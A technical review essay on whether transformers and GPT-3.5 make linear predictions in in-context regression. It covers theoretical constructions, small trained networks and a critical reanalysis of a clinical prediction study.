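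For a single feature, the OLS prediction at x is ȳ + (C/V)(x − x̄), where x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the demonstrations, C is the covariance of feature and label, and V is the variance of the feature. In *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task*, Hagiwara (2026) built a two-layer transformer that computes this formula without gradient steps. The division by V comes from layer normalisation, a standard component that divides each vector by the standard deviation of its entries. Suppose a vector holds V, −V, a tiny number ε and −ε. Its standard deviation is almost exactly V/√2, so normalisation turns ε into about √2ε/V. If ε is proportional to C(x − x̄), the result is proportional to (C/V)(x − x̄), the second term of the formula.

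The trick is not quite exact, because ε also contributes to the standard deviation. When the query is far enough from the demonstrations, ε is no longer tiny and the prediction flattens, although with a smaller scale for ε this happens only at a greater distance. The construction also needs many demonstrations, because the averages include the query's own row. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, fixed this second problem by masking the query when the network computes the averages.

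### Softmax attention and kernel regression

With the softmax back in place, a layer that copies labels can no longer produce arbitrary weighted sums. For a single feature and scores of βxᵢx, where β is a positive constant, its prediction is

Σ yᵢ exp(βxᵢx) / Σ exp(βxᵢx)

This is kernel regression, with exp(βxᵢx) as the measure of similarity. When all the demonstrations are the same distance from zero, it matches regression with a Gaussian kernel of width 1/√β, because exp(βxᵢx) differs from exp(−β(x − xᵢ)²/2) only by factors that cancel.

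Put two demonstrations in the prompt, one with label −1 at x = −1 and one with label 1 at x = 1. The formula becomes

(exp(βx) − exp(−βx)) / (exp(βx) + exp(−βx)) = tanh(βx)

Near zero, tanh(βx) is almost equal to βx. Further from zero it levels off, because an average of −1 and 1 must lie between them. At β = 0.5, the predictor gives 0.05 at x = 0.1, 0.46 at x = 1 and 0.99 at x = 5, while the straight line 0.5x gives 0.05, 0.5 and 2.5.

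The table shows the best-fitting lines for this predictor when the queries are spread evenly over a narrow range and a wide one.

| Range of queries | Implied weight | Root-mean-square miss | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.006 | 0.9996 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.95 |

The predictor clearly passes the narrow test but fails the wider one, despite an R² of 0.95. The typical error is about thirty times larger there, the implied weight has nearly halved, and at x = 5 the fitted line predicts 1.3, which is higher than any label in the prompt. The failure becomes more obvious as β grows, because the predictor approaches a step from −1 to 1 and R² over any range centred on zero falls towards 0.75.

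The near-linearity close to zero is not special to two demonstrations. When all the scores are small, the exponential is nearly a straight line, and the softmax prediction is approximately

ȳ + βx (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ

This is the linear-attention formula with an intercept and centred features. It also shows how a network with softmax attention could stay linear over a wide range, by keeping the scores small and enlarging the output afterwards. For instance, 50 tanh(0.01x) is 2.498 at x = 5, very close to the 2.5 given by the line 0.5x. The output is limited to the labels' range only when it is an average of the labels. Softmax attention can therefore easily produce predictions that level off, but does not always do so.

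### Kernel regression as an account of language models

Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression* that pretrained language models do something like kernel regression. Their theory treats pretraining text as the output of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unseen states and emits a word at each step. Each task has its own starting state. Under further assumptions, including that tasks are easy enough to tell apart, they prove that the ideal prediction from n demonstrations approaches a similarity-weighted average of the demonstrations' labels as n grows. An error remains if the task's text has different statistics from the pretraining text.

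The similarity in their theorem is a dot product, without the exponential of softmax attention. The average in the proof is (1/n) Σ yᵢ φ(x)ᵀΣ⁻¹φ(xᵢ), where φ(x) is a vector that summarises the text of an input and Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of a covariance matrix of such vectors. This is the linear-attention formula with φ(x) in place of x and Σ⁻¹ in place of Γ, so the predictions of a model that followed the theory would be linear in φ(x). Whether they would also be linear in a patient's blood pressure depends on how φ changes as the digits in the prompt change, which the theory doesn't specify.

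Han and colleagues looked for evidence in GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, mainly on a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative. Much of the model's attention to the demonstrations was on their labels, as the theory requires. For each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel within a layer), they averaged the demonstrations' labels using the head's attention weights and compared the label with the highest score to the model's answer. The best of the 448 heads agreed with the model on 89.2% of reviews according to the paper's text, but 86.4% according to its summary table. On five other datasets, the best head agreed with the model in between 63% and 84% of cases.

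These figures are only suggestive. Picking the best of 448 heads by its score inflates that score, and chance agreement on a two-label task is about 50%. When Han and colleagues used a single head for all six tasks, agreement ranged from 62% to 82%. The comparison also covers only the top label, but a test of linearity needs the probabilities, which can differ greatly even when two predictors nearly always choose the same label. Han and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain two other observations. Reordering the demonstrations changes a language model's answers, although an average does not depend on order, and random labels often do surprisingly little harm.

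### An ideal predictor that considers only linear functions

Suppose we know that the true rule is some weighted sum w·x, but not which one. We start with a prior distribution over w and update it on the demonstrations D. The prediction with the smallest expected squared error is the average of w·x over the updated distribution. Since x is the same for every candidate w, it comes out of the average:

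E[w·x | D] = E[w | D]·x

The ideal prediction is linear in the query, and its weights are the average weights given the demonstrations. Changing the prior can change these weights, but the prediction stays linear, and neither the prior nor the noise has to be Gaussian. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the average weights are those of ridge regression if both are Gaussian and the prior has mean zero and the same variance for each weight.

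They can, however, make the prediction non-linear in the labels. Suppose the slope is either 1 or −1, with equal prior probability, and the prompt has one demonstration at x = 1 with label y and Gaussian noise of variance 1. The odds of a slope of 1 are then exp(2y), so the average slope is tanh(y) and the prediction for a query x is tanh(y)·x. This is the reverse of the softmax example, where the prediction was linear in the labels and non-linear in the query.

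The argument assumes that the query carries no information about w, but it might. Suppose half of all tasks use z-scores and have a slope of 1, while the other half use a unit in which the feature's standard deviation is 5 and the slope is 0.2. A query of 5 almost certainly comes from the second kind of task. Without demonstrations, the ideal prediction is therefore non-linear in x, even though every possible rule is linear. It is 0.80 at x = 1 and only 1.00 at x = 5. This matters most for description-only prompts that don't state the units, because the query's values are then the only numerical clue to the task.

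A prior that gives some weight to non-linear functions can also make the prediction non-linear. Suppose the rule is y = x or y = x³, with equal probability, and the demonstrations lie at −1, 0 and 1 with labels −1, 0 and 1. Both rules fit perfectly, so the ideal prediction is their average, (x + x³)/2. At x = 2 it is 5, while the line through the demonstrations gives 2. Language models are trained on text about thresholds, doses whose effects level off and scales that stop at 10, so their priors probably include some non-linear functions. Non-linear predictions may therefore be reasonable even when the demonstrations lie on a line.

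### Why averaging bends logits

For a yes-or-no outcome, suppose every candidate rule is a logistic regression, so the logit is exactly w·x for some unknown w. The same argument fails here, and the ideal logit is not E[w | D]·x, because the ideal predictor averages probabilities, and probability is a nonlinear function of the logit.

A standard approximation shows the size of the effect. Take a single feature and suppose that, after the demonstrations, the weight has a Gaussian distribution with mean m and variance v. The logit a = wx then has mean mx and variance vx². The logistic function is close to Φ(ca), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Choosing c² = π/8 gives the two curves the same slope at zero. The advantage of Φ is that its average over a Gaussian has an exact formula. Φ(ca) is the probability that a standard Gaussian Z is less than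 ca, and Z − ca is itself Gaussian, with mean −cmx and variance 1 + c²vx². The averaged probability is therefore Φ(cmx/√(1 + c²vx²)), and converting back to the logistic function gives

logit ≈ mx / √(1 + πvx²/8)

With m = 1 and v = 1, the logit is about 0.85 at x = 1. At x = 5 it is about 1.5, whereas the average weight alone would give 5. The reason is easiest to see when x is very large. Each candidate rule then gives a probability close to 0 or 1, so the averaged probability is close to the probability that w is positive. That probability is 84%, and the ideal prediction cannot exceed it for any x.

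So a predictor that considers only logistic regressions, and handles its uncertainty perfectly, would fail a linearity test on logits over a range of −5 to 5. The logits become more linear as the demonstrations reduce uncertainty about the weight. With v = 0.01, the logit at x = 5 is about 4.8. A method that fits one set of logistic weights and ignores the remaining uncertainty, as ordinary logistic regression does, would pass at any sample size. For classification, therefore, how well a linear model fits the logits doesn't show whether the predictions are ideal Bayesian ones. This problem doesn't arise with numerical outcomes, because the ideal forecast averages the weighted sums directly.

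### From possible networks to pretrained ones

A construction proves that some setting of a network's weights carries out a given method, but not that training produces that setting. Akyürek and colleagues say that trained networks might implement other algorithms. When Hagiwara trained ten small networks to reproduce OLS predictions, only two showed a strong sign of dividing by the variance as the construction does.

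The optimality results concern training in a simplified setting. The prompts contain vectors of exact numbers, the tasks are all regressions, and the network is one layer of linear attention, which under these conditions can produce little other than a linear predictor. A pretrained language model instead receives numbers as text, such as "−0.3", often split across several tokens, and has dozens of layers with softmax attention, feed-forward networks and layer normalisation. Its training text contains few regression problems in this form. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. The Bayesian argument requires no assumptions about the network, but applying it requires knowing the prior, and nobody has written down the prior that a language model acquires in training.

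One exact result does cover standard transformer layers. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by a feed-forward network whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention output at the query's position without the demonstrations, and a′ the output with them. Deleting the demonstrations and adding the matrix

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ/‖a‖²

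to W leaves the result unchanged, because (W + ΔW)a = Wa′. The demonstrations act exactly like a change to the network's weights, which may sound like proof that the model fits a regression to them. With linear attention and suitably chosen weights, the change does reproduce one step of gradient descent. But the identity holds for any weights, including random ones, and both a and a′ depend on the query, so each query gets its own ΔW. A linear predictor has to use the same weights for every query. If the weights may vary with the query, even x² counts as a weight times a feature, with x as the weight.

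## Small transformers trained on regression problems

Only experiments can show whether training leads a transformer to use least squares. Several groups have trained small transformers from random weights using only regression problems. Each training prompt contains demonstrations of one randomly drawn rule, and training reduces the network's squared error in predicting the next label. The experimenters choose the rules, noise and network size, so they know what causes a change in the predictions.

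The networks in these experiments receive exact numbers instead of text, and they are tested on the same kind of problem they were trained on. When every training rule is linear, the predictor with the lowest expected error is also linear, by the Bayesian argument above. A linear result therefore means that training came close to the optimum, but it is weak evidence that a language model trained on text also predicts linearly.

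### Least squares with twenty features

Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer network with the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but with only 9.5 million parameters. They drew each row's 20 feature values and each rule's 20 true weights from standard Gaussians, and added no noise to the labels. They divided every squared error by 20, so always predicting zero gives an error of about 1.

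Twenty demonstrations are just enough to determine the rule, so OLS then has an error of 0. The network's error was 0.02 with 20 demonstrations and 0.0006 with 40. Averaging the labels of the nearest demonstrations gave much larger errors, as did using the average of yᵢxᵢ as the weights, which amounts to one gradient step from zero. Memorised rules could not explain the network's accuracy, because even the best of the 32 million weight vectors covered in training would have left an error of about 0.2 on a new rule.

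Garg and colleagues also held the demonstrations fixed and moved the query outwards from the origin in a random direction to see how the predictions changed. The predictions followed the true straight line while the query's length was near those common in training. Doubling the query's length, or dividing it by 16, raised the error only a little, and the error grew slowly beyond that range.

As a second check, they computed the gradient of the prediction with respect to the query, which for a linear predictor is its weight vector. With 20 or more demonstrations, the gradient pointed almost exactly along the true weights. With fewer, it pointed along the component of the true weights in the span of the demonstration inputs, as the minimum-norm OLS solution does. This check covers only the gradient's direction, so it can't distinguish a linear predictor from tanh(w·x), which levels off but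 whose gradient also points along w everywhere. The plots along a line are better evidence of linearity.

### The same network trained on other rules

Garg and colleagues then trained a network of the same design on data generated by different rules. In one experiment, only 3 of each rule's 20 true weights were nonzero. These rules are still linear, so the ideal prediction remains linear in the query. With 10 demonstrations, the network's error was 0.09, compared with 0.08 for the lasso and a much higher error for OLS. Training had adapted the network to rules whose weights are mostly zero.

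A network trained on decision trees learned a very different predictor. Each tree applied four yes-or-no tests to the signs of features and returned one of 16 values. After 100 demonstrations the network had an error of 0.12, while XGBoost, a widely used method for fitting trees, had 0.62. For trees drawn this way, even the best-fitting linear function has an average error of about 0.74, because most of the variation in a tree's output comes from combinations of test results. The network's predictions must therefore have been strongly non-linear.

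When the rules were small neural networks, the transformer's error alone doesn't show whether its predictions were non-linear. Each rule was a sum of 100 units of the form max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the features, and the transformer's error after 100 demonstrations was 0.17. When z is Gaussian, a constant plus a straight line accounts for 82% of the mean square of such a unit, so the best linear function would have an error of about 0.18.

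The results on decision trees show that a standard transformer can make nonlinear predictions. With the architecture held fixed, the functions used in training determined whether the predictions were linear.

### Noise and depth

Akyürek and colleagues tested which method a transformer's predictions match most closely. They used 8 features and 40 pairs per prompt, and chose a 16-layer network after searching over sizes. On noiseless data, the squared difference between the transformer's predictions and those of ordinary least squares, divided by the number of features, was below 0.01 for almost any number of demonstrations, and so was the difference in implied weights. Nearest neighbours, ridge regression and single gradient steps all matched the transformer less closely.

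These figures also limit how non-linear the network's predictions could be. With independent standard features, the prediction difference is the weight difference plus the approximation error, so the approximation error was also below 0.01. On the same scale, the variance of the OLS predictions averages 1 when a prompt has at least 8 demonstrations. A linear function therefore accounts for about 99% or more of the variation in the network's predictions.

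When the labels are noisy, OLS is no longer the best choice. Akyürek and colleagues varied the noise variance σ² and the variance τ² of the true weights, and trained a network on each combination. In every case, the network's predictions were closest to those of ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², the penalty that minimises expected error. The network learned this amount of shrinkage from its training prompts, although its design includes no penalty.

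Smaller networks fell short of the optimum, and the method they most resembled depended on their depth. On noiseless data, networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched OLS. A one-layer network was closer to a single gradient step than to the other methods, but the match was still poor. Its predictions may therefore not have been close to any linear function, and a label such as "gradient descent" identifies only the closest of the methods compared.

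### Looking for the weights inside the network

If a network computes regression weights and then applies them, its internal vectors should contain those weights. Akyürek and colleagues looked for them with probes, small models trained to recover a chosen quantity from the vectors at one layer while the transformer stays frozen. On problems with four features, they probed for the OLS weights and for the sum of yᵢxᵢ, which both gradient descent and ridge regression use.

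The probes recovered both quantities, in a plausible order. Neither was readable from the input layer, but the sum became readable around layer 7 and the OLS weights around layer 12. The control was another transformer trained on a task with the same weights in every prompt, which removed the need to infer them from the examples. Probes recovered the quantities much less well from that network.

A small neural network worked better as a probe than a linear model did, so the transformer did not store the weights as a plain list of numbers the way the hand-built constructions do. This weakens the evidence somewhat, because a flexible probe can do part of the calculation itself. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the transformer uses what the probe found. Testing that would require altering the stored weights and checking whether the predictions change to match.

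Hagiwara instead trained a much simpler network on problems with a single feature. Training included a penalty on the absolute sizes of the network's weights, which pushes unneeded weights to zero and makes the rest easier to interpret. The target was the OLS prediction itself. In a numerical example, a network with the query masked from the averages came to use the closed-form formula. Because setting OLS as the target makes this outcome more likely, the example shows that training can reach the formula, but not that it usually does.

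### Few training tasks or many

Garg and Akyürek drew a new rule for almost every training prompt. In text, by contrast, some tasks recur constantly and many never appear. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues therefore fixed a set of M weight vectors in advance and drew the weights for every training prompt from that set. The problems had 8 features, up to 16 demonstrations and a noise variance of 0.25.

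The ideal predictor for such training knows the M weight vectors and asks which of them fit the demonstrations. It uses the weighted average

ŵ = Σ pᵢw⁽ⁱ⁾, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−Σⱼ(yⱼ − w⁽ⁱ⁾·xⱼ)²/2σ²)

where the inner sum runs over the demonstrations, and predicts ŵ·x. For rules drawn from the full Gaussian distribution, the ideal predictor is instead ridge regression with λ = σ².

Suppose the set contains two single-feature rules, with slopes 1 and 3, and the prompt has one demonstration, with x = 1 and label 2.2. The rules' squared errors are 1.44 and 0.64, so the second rule is e^1.6, or about 5, times as probable as the first, and the probability-weighted average slope is 2.66. Ridge regression gives a slope of 2.2/1.25 = 1.76.

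| Predictor | Slope | Prediction at x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of memorised rules | 2.66 | 2.66 | 5.33 | 7.99 |
| Ridge regression | 1.76 | 1.76 | 3.52 | 5.28 |

A network that has memorised its training tasks and one that has learned a general regression method both make predictions that are linear in the query, with no intercept. A network that moves from one solution to the other changes the weights it applies to the query, but its predictions stay linear throughout. A linearity test therefore cannot show whether a network has memorised its training tasks.

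Changing the labels can distinguish ridge regression from memorising. If the label rises from 2.2 to 2.4 and then to 2.6, the ridge slope increases by 0.16 each time. The memorising slope increases by 0.26 and then by only 0.06 as it approaches 3.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network of Raventós and colleagues behaved like the memorising predictor, doing very well on those tasks and badly on new ones. As the number of tasks grew, it approached ridge regression much sooner than the memorising predictor did. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more training on the same tasks brought the network closer to the memorising predictor, while above it more training brought the network closer to ridge regression. The result above the threshold is surprising because memorising always gives a lower training error when the number of tasks is finite.

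The threshold depends on the network. A smaller four-layer network crossed it between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, found that a two-layer network ended up near the memorising predictor when trained on 128 tasks or fewer, and near ridge when trained on 362 or more. With 16 to 128 tasks, it first approached ridge and later moved away. The weights a network uses can therefore depend on when training stops.

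Researchers disagree about what happens when a transformer is trained on many different tasks. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue that longer training still favours memorisation, though the shift is very slow. Their clearest evidence comes from a different problem, guessing the mix of balls in an urn, so it doesn't directly contradict the regression results. Carroll and colleagues saw no departure from ridge regression when task diversity was high, and they did not settle on a reason.

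Wurgaft and colleagues also model the networks that fall between memorising and generalising. They treat each network as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictors, which explained the networks' predictions on regression with an average R² of 0.97. The weights depend on the training and not on the query, so the average of the two linear predictors is also linear. The remaining 3% of the variation could be non-linear.

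Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, suggest why a network should pass through ridge regression before it memorises the training tasks. They analysed kernel machines, which fit combinations of fixed features of the whole prompt, and found that these learn the memorising predictor in stages. The machines first learn the average training task, then a term proportional to (Σ yᵢxᵢ)·x, which already approximates ridge regression when there are many demonstrations, and finally the terms that single out individual training tasks. These last terms contain several factors of the labels but only one of the query, so the part of the solution that matters is linear in the query at every stage.

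The theory implies that the number of tasks matters mainly because a larger random set looks more Gaussian. Turnbull and Simon tested this on transformers trained on 256 tasks each. When they chose a set of tasks with the fourth-order statistics of a Gaussian, the network stayed close to ridge regression throughout training, whereas an ordinary random set of the same size led to memorisation. They measured errors on new tasks, not linearity, so the transformers' linearity is inferred from the theory.

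Training tasks can also share a structure when there are many of them. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, studied one layer of linear attention trained on tasks whose weight vectors all lie in a small subspace. The layer learns to estimate the weights from the demonstrations and discard the part of the estimate outside the subspace. This improves predictions for tasks similar to the training tasks and worsens them for unrelated ones. In both cases, the predictions remain linear in the query.

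### Outside the training range

All these matches with OLS and ridge come from queries and rules like those in training. Garg and colleagues found that larger changes of scale increased the error. With 40 demonstrations, multiplying the true weights by 3 raised it from 0.0006 to 0.028, and multiplying all the inputs by 3 raised it to 0.58, although OLS would still be exact in both cases. Other changes mattered less. When the demonstrations all came from one corner of the space and the query usually came from another, the error was only 0.004, which rules out simple copying from near neighbours.

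Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) focused on such failures in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*. They trained more than 30 small transformers, with 1 to 18 layers, on rules of the form ax + b. For the basic version, they drew a, b and x from standard Gaussians. They tested the networks on rules with larger coefficients.

Every network had limits, called boundary values, that its predictions did not cross. One network trained on functions ax + b with a, b and x between −5 and 5, so the labels could not exceed 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. Given demonstrations of 9x, its predictions followed the line up to about 30 and then went flat. At more extreme values of x, predictions could become erratic.

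A linearity test could easily miss a cap on a predictor's output. For example, suppose a predictor equals 9x but is capped at ±30, and the queries are spread evenly from −5 to 5. The best-fitting line has an R² of 0.98, but its slope is 7.7 instead of 9 and its root-mean-square error is 3.2.

Naim and colleagues conclude that the networks don't perform linear regression. They argue that a network that worked out a and b from noiseless demonstrations would predict correctly at every scale, and theirs didn't. They suggest that the networks interpolate between patterns stored during training, but acknowledge that they haven't shown this.

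The dispute is partly about what earlier work claimed. Garg and colleagues took the match with OLS as evidence of a procedure that works on prompts drawn from the training distribution, and did not claim that the match held at every scale. Naim and colleagues agree that their networks have almost no error under those conditions, so the two papers are compatible on the linearity of predictions within the training range. They disagree about which procedure the network uses. The boundary values are weaker evidence on that question than they seem, because a network could compute the right line and still be unable to output large numbers.

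We can estimate how much of the error such a limit would cause. The table shows the squared errors that Naim and colleagues report for a 12-layer network trained on standard Gaussians, as the standard deviation of a and b grows. The last row shows the errors we calculated for a predictor that runs OLS perfectly and then cuts its answer off at ±13.7, the boundary they measured for this network.

| Standard deviation of a and b | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
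|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12-layer network | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| Always predicting zero | 2.2 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 199.3 |
| Average of three nearest demonstrations | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| OLS cut off at ±13.7 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 41 |

The cut-off would account for about two thirds of the network's error at a standard deviation of 5, and a little over half at 10. The rest must have another source, perhaps the very large labels in the demonstrations, which were rare or absent in training. So the network could still be running something like least squares within its range, but it isn't running a general procedure that works at any scale.

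*Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) found the same levelling-off for polynomial rules and traced it to the readout, the last stage, which turns an internal vector into a prediction. In networks of the GPT-2 type, layer normalisation limits the length of the final vector, and a fixed linear map then converts that vector to a number. This limits the size of the output for any prompt, so the network cannot be linear over an unlimited range, whatever its earlier layers compute.

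Training on a wider range of coefficients moves the boundaries outwards but reduces precision. Naim and colleagues compared two six-layer networks on inputs between −1 and 1. One had trained on coefficients drawn from a standard Gaussian, the other on coefficients drawn uniformly from −5 to 5. When the test coefficients had a standard deviation of 10, the Gaussian-trained network had an error of 50 and the other had an error of 15. When the standard deviation was 1, their errors were 0.00 and 0.02 respectively.

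## The test applied to GPT-3.5 on synthetic and clinical data

GPT-3.5-turbo was trained on ordinary text, while the small transformers were trained only on regression problems. It is the only pretrained language model to which Capstick and colleagues applied the linearity test. The test was secondary to their main aim, which was to help clinicians fit linear models when few patients have known outcomes. Their method, AutoElicit, prompts a language model to guess a mean and a standard deviation for each weight in the linear model. A statistician can treat these guesses as a prior and update it on real data.

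An alternative is to skip the linear model and ask the language model for predictions directly. To compare the two approaches, Capstick and colleagues needed the weights implied by the direct predictions, so they told GPT-3.5 to predict with a linear model and then fitted one to its answers.

### Results on six tasks

One task was synthetic, with three features drawn from standard Gaussians and labels equal to 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ plus a little noise. The other five were clinical, and four of them used public datasets. The fifth used private records from a study of people living with dementia, covering 371 days from 78 people. The task was to predict whether a person had a urinary tract infection on a given day from ten measurements of physiology and activity at home.

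| Task | Outcome | Features | Error, description-only | Error with 25 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Number | 3 | High | High |
| Urinary infection | Yes or no | 10 | Low | Not tested |
| Heart disease | Yes or no | 10 | Low | Higher, but still low |
| Hypothyroid | Yes or no | 4 | Low | Large |
| Diabetes | Number | 10 | Low | Higher, but still low |
| Breast cancer | Yes or no | 30 | Low | Large |

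Without demonstrations, a linear model fitted the predictions closely on all five clinical tasks. With demonstrations, Capstick and colleagues counted the predictions as reliably linear only for diabetes and heart disease, two of the five tasks they tested. They left out the infection task because using demonstrations would have meant sending private records to an outside company.

"Low" and "large" are judgements based on histograms of the errors from the 500 fits per task, with no numerical threshold between them. The next table gives the approximate upper end of each histogram. The errors for the synthetic and diabetes tasks are in squared units of the outcome, and the others are in squared logits.

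| Task | Description-only | With demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 30 | 40 |
| Urinary infection | 15 | – |
| Heart disease | 20 | 30 |
| Hypothyroid | 30 | 60 |
| Diabetes | 2 | 4 |
| Breast cancer | 20 | 40 |

Most of the fits have low error, but some errors are large. A mean squared error of 20 means a typical miss of about 4.5 logits, the distance between a probability of 50% and one of 99%. In the description-only histograms for urinary infection, heart disease and hypothyroid, a single bar near zero holds roughly half of the fits or more, and a thin tail extends to the right.

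The errors are more spread out when the prompt includes demonstrations. The tallest bar of the histogram still holds at least a quarter of the fits for heart disease, but less than a fifth for hypothyroid. Tasks with "low" and "large" errors therefore differ in how often the linear fit failed badly, which happened for at least a few prompts on every clinical task.

### Failure on a stated formula

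The synthetic task should have been the easiest. The prompt described GPT-3.5 as a linear regression predictor, gave the equation with all its coefficients, and told the model to use it. Following the equation would have produced an approximation error of zero. But GPT-3.5 predicted badly, and it avoided negative numbers even though half of the correct answers were negative.

We can calculate how the fit would change if the model avoided negative numbers. With each feature spread evenly between −5 and 5, the correct answers have a mean of zero and a variance of 50. The table compares three predictors: one that follows the formula, one that replaces every negative answer with zero, and one that gets the size right but drops the minus sign.

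| Predictor | Implied weights | Intercept | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the formula | 2, −1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces negatives by zero | 1, −0.5, 0.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Drops the minus sign | 0, 0, 0 | 5.8 | 16.0 |

The weights in the second row are exactly half the true ones because max(0, y) equals y/2 + |y|/2, and |y| is symmetric, so it adds nothing to any slope. The third predictor is |y| alone, so its slopes are all zero.

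The weights implied by GPT-3.5's answers are consistent with this explanation. Excluding the most extreme 5% of them, the description-only weights stayed below 2, the true weight of the first feature. But trouble with signs probably doesn't explain everything, because some fits had errors near 30, about twice what dropping every minus sign would produce. Arithmetic mistakes could account for the rest.

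GPT-3.5 could repeat the equation's weights but did not reliably apply them to a row of numbers. When Capstick and colleagues gave it the same equation and asked for a prior on each weight, it returned narrow distributions close to 2, −1 and 1.

This failure casts doubt on the clinical results too. If GPT-3.5 couldn't compute a weighted sum of three features when given the weights, it probably didn't choose ten weights for heart disease and apply them correctly to every query. The low clinical errors could have come from rough guesses that changed gradually with the features, or from answers that barely changed between queries.

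### Low errors and small weights

The description-only weights on the clinical tasks were small. For urinary infection, nearly all lay within about 0.2 of zero. Even a weight of 0.1 has a clear effect over the wide range of these queries, since moving its feature from −5 to 5 raises the probability from 38% to 62% when the other features are average. For a real patient whose value on that feature is one standard deviation above average, the same weight raises the probability only from 50% to 52.5%.

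Weights of this size could also arise by chance. Suppose a predictor ignored all ten features and its logits varied randomly from query to query, with a standard deviation of 1. A linear model fitted to 25 such answers would have weights with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so 95% of them would fall within about 0.2 of zero. The expected approximation error would be 0.56, at the far left of the histogram for urinary infection. A predictor with no linear relationship to the features could therefore produce both the low errors and the narrow spread of weights.

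This doesn't show that GPT-3.5 ignored the features. Capstick and colleagues point out that the distributions of weights differed between datasets, and conclude that the model drew on some knowledge of each task. But the distributions would also differ if the answers were more scattered for some datasets than for others. Better evidence would be a weight whose average over the 500 fits was clearly nonzero and had the sign doctors expect. An R² for each fit would also help.

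GPT-3.5's predictions apparently did not reflect all the information the model had about urinary infections. When Capstick and colleagues prompted it directly for a prior, the median weights were 0.25 for bathroom visits, 0.20 for waking at night and 0.42 for the number of previous infections. All three have the sign clinicians would expect, and the last is larger than nearly all the weights implied by the model's predictions.

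Capstick and colleagues compared the two sets of weights as a whole using the energy statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. It was 0.39 for urinary infection, 0.38 for diabetes, 0.31 for breast cancer, 0.18 for heart disease and 0.15 for hypothyroid. They suspect that the model failed to use its knowledge when making predictions, and that the stated priors reflected that knowledge better.

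That is plausible for urinary infection, where the stated weights make medical sense. The size of the mismatch is harder to interpret. Fitting to 25 noisy answers scatters the implied weights, which raises the energy statistic even if the underlying weights are the same as the stated ones. The two prompts also differed. Only the prompt for a prior included an instruction to think about whether each feature was positively or negatively correlated with the outcome, which may have drawn out knowledge that the prediction prompt did not.

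### What the instruction to be linear changes

Every prompt called for a linear model, so a low error partly measures how well GPT-3.5 followed that instruction. A high error is easier to interpret because it occurred despite the instruction, and it is fairly strong evidence that the predictions weren't linear.

The instruction that the answer must be a weighted sum made sense for Capstick and colleagues, because they wanted weights to compare with a prior on weights. But a doctor who pastes in a row of test results is unlikely to add that instruction.

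### Why demonstrations might worsen the fit

Capstick and colleagues attribute the larger errors to the difficulty of learning from a prompt's demonstrations while also following its instruction to be linear. They add on their project page that demonstrations make the prompt much longer.

Prompt length alone doesn't explain the pattern of results. Twenty-five demonstrations contain 100 feature values for hypothyroid, 250 for heart disease or diabetes, and 750 for breast cancer, yet hypothyroid had one of the two worst fits of the four clinical tasks. Running the same task with 5, 10 and 25 demonstrations would show whether the error grows with length. Leaving out the instruction would test whether its conflict with the demonstrations contributes to the error.

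An earlier round of the same experiments included two non-medical tasks, predicting California house values and wine quality. For wine quality, as for heart disease, the error rose with demonstrations but stayed low. Capstick and colleagues describe the error for house values in the same way, but the upper end of its histogram fell from about 60 without demonstrations to about 2 with them, which suggests that demonstrations can also make predictions more linear. This is probably because the model could infer the units from the labels. Without labels, a model has to guess whether to answer in dollars, thousands or hundreds of thousands, and switching units between queries ruins any linear fit.

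The approximation error on the clinical tasks may have increased partly because the model became more responsive to the features. For heart disease, the range of implied weights roughly doubled when the prompt included demonstrations, from about ±0.5 to about ±1. Doubling all of a predictor's logits quadruples its approximation error without making it any less linear.

Three other explanations are compatible with the results, and the study tested none of them.

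Demonstrations for a yes-or-no task are labeled 0 or 1, and a model that imitates them may answer with probabilities very close to 0 or 1. The size of the hypothyroid errors suggests that this happened. The error of the best-fitting line can't exceed the variance of the logits, because a flat line at the mean logit has an error equal to that variance. If every probability lies between 0.01 and 0.99, every logit is within 4.6 of zero, so the error can't exceed about 21. For probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, the limit is about 48. Errors near 60 therefore require some probabilities even closer to 0 or 1, or answers of exactly 0 or 1 that the analysis replaced with such values.

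Saturation might also explain why hypothyroid and breast cancer fared worse than heart disease. Ordinary linear models that Capstick and colleagues trained on up to 50 patients reached about 90% accuracy on hypothyroid and breast cancer but only about 70% on heart disease. When classes are easy to tell apart, a good predictor should give probabilities closer to 0 or 1, where small irregularities become large errors in logits. Diabetes has a numerical outcome, so it avoids this problem. One could check this explanation by fitting the logistic curve to the probabilities themselves and seeing whether hypothyroid still stood out.

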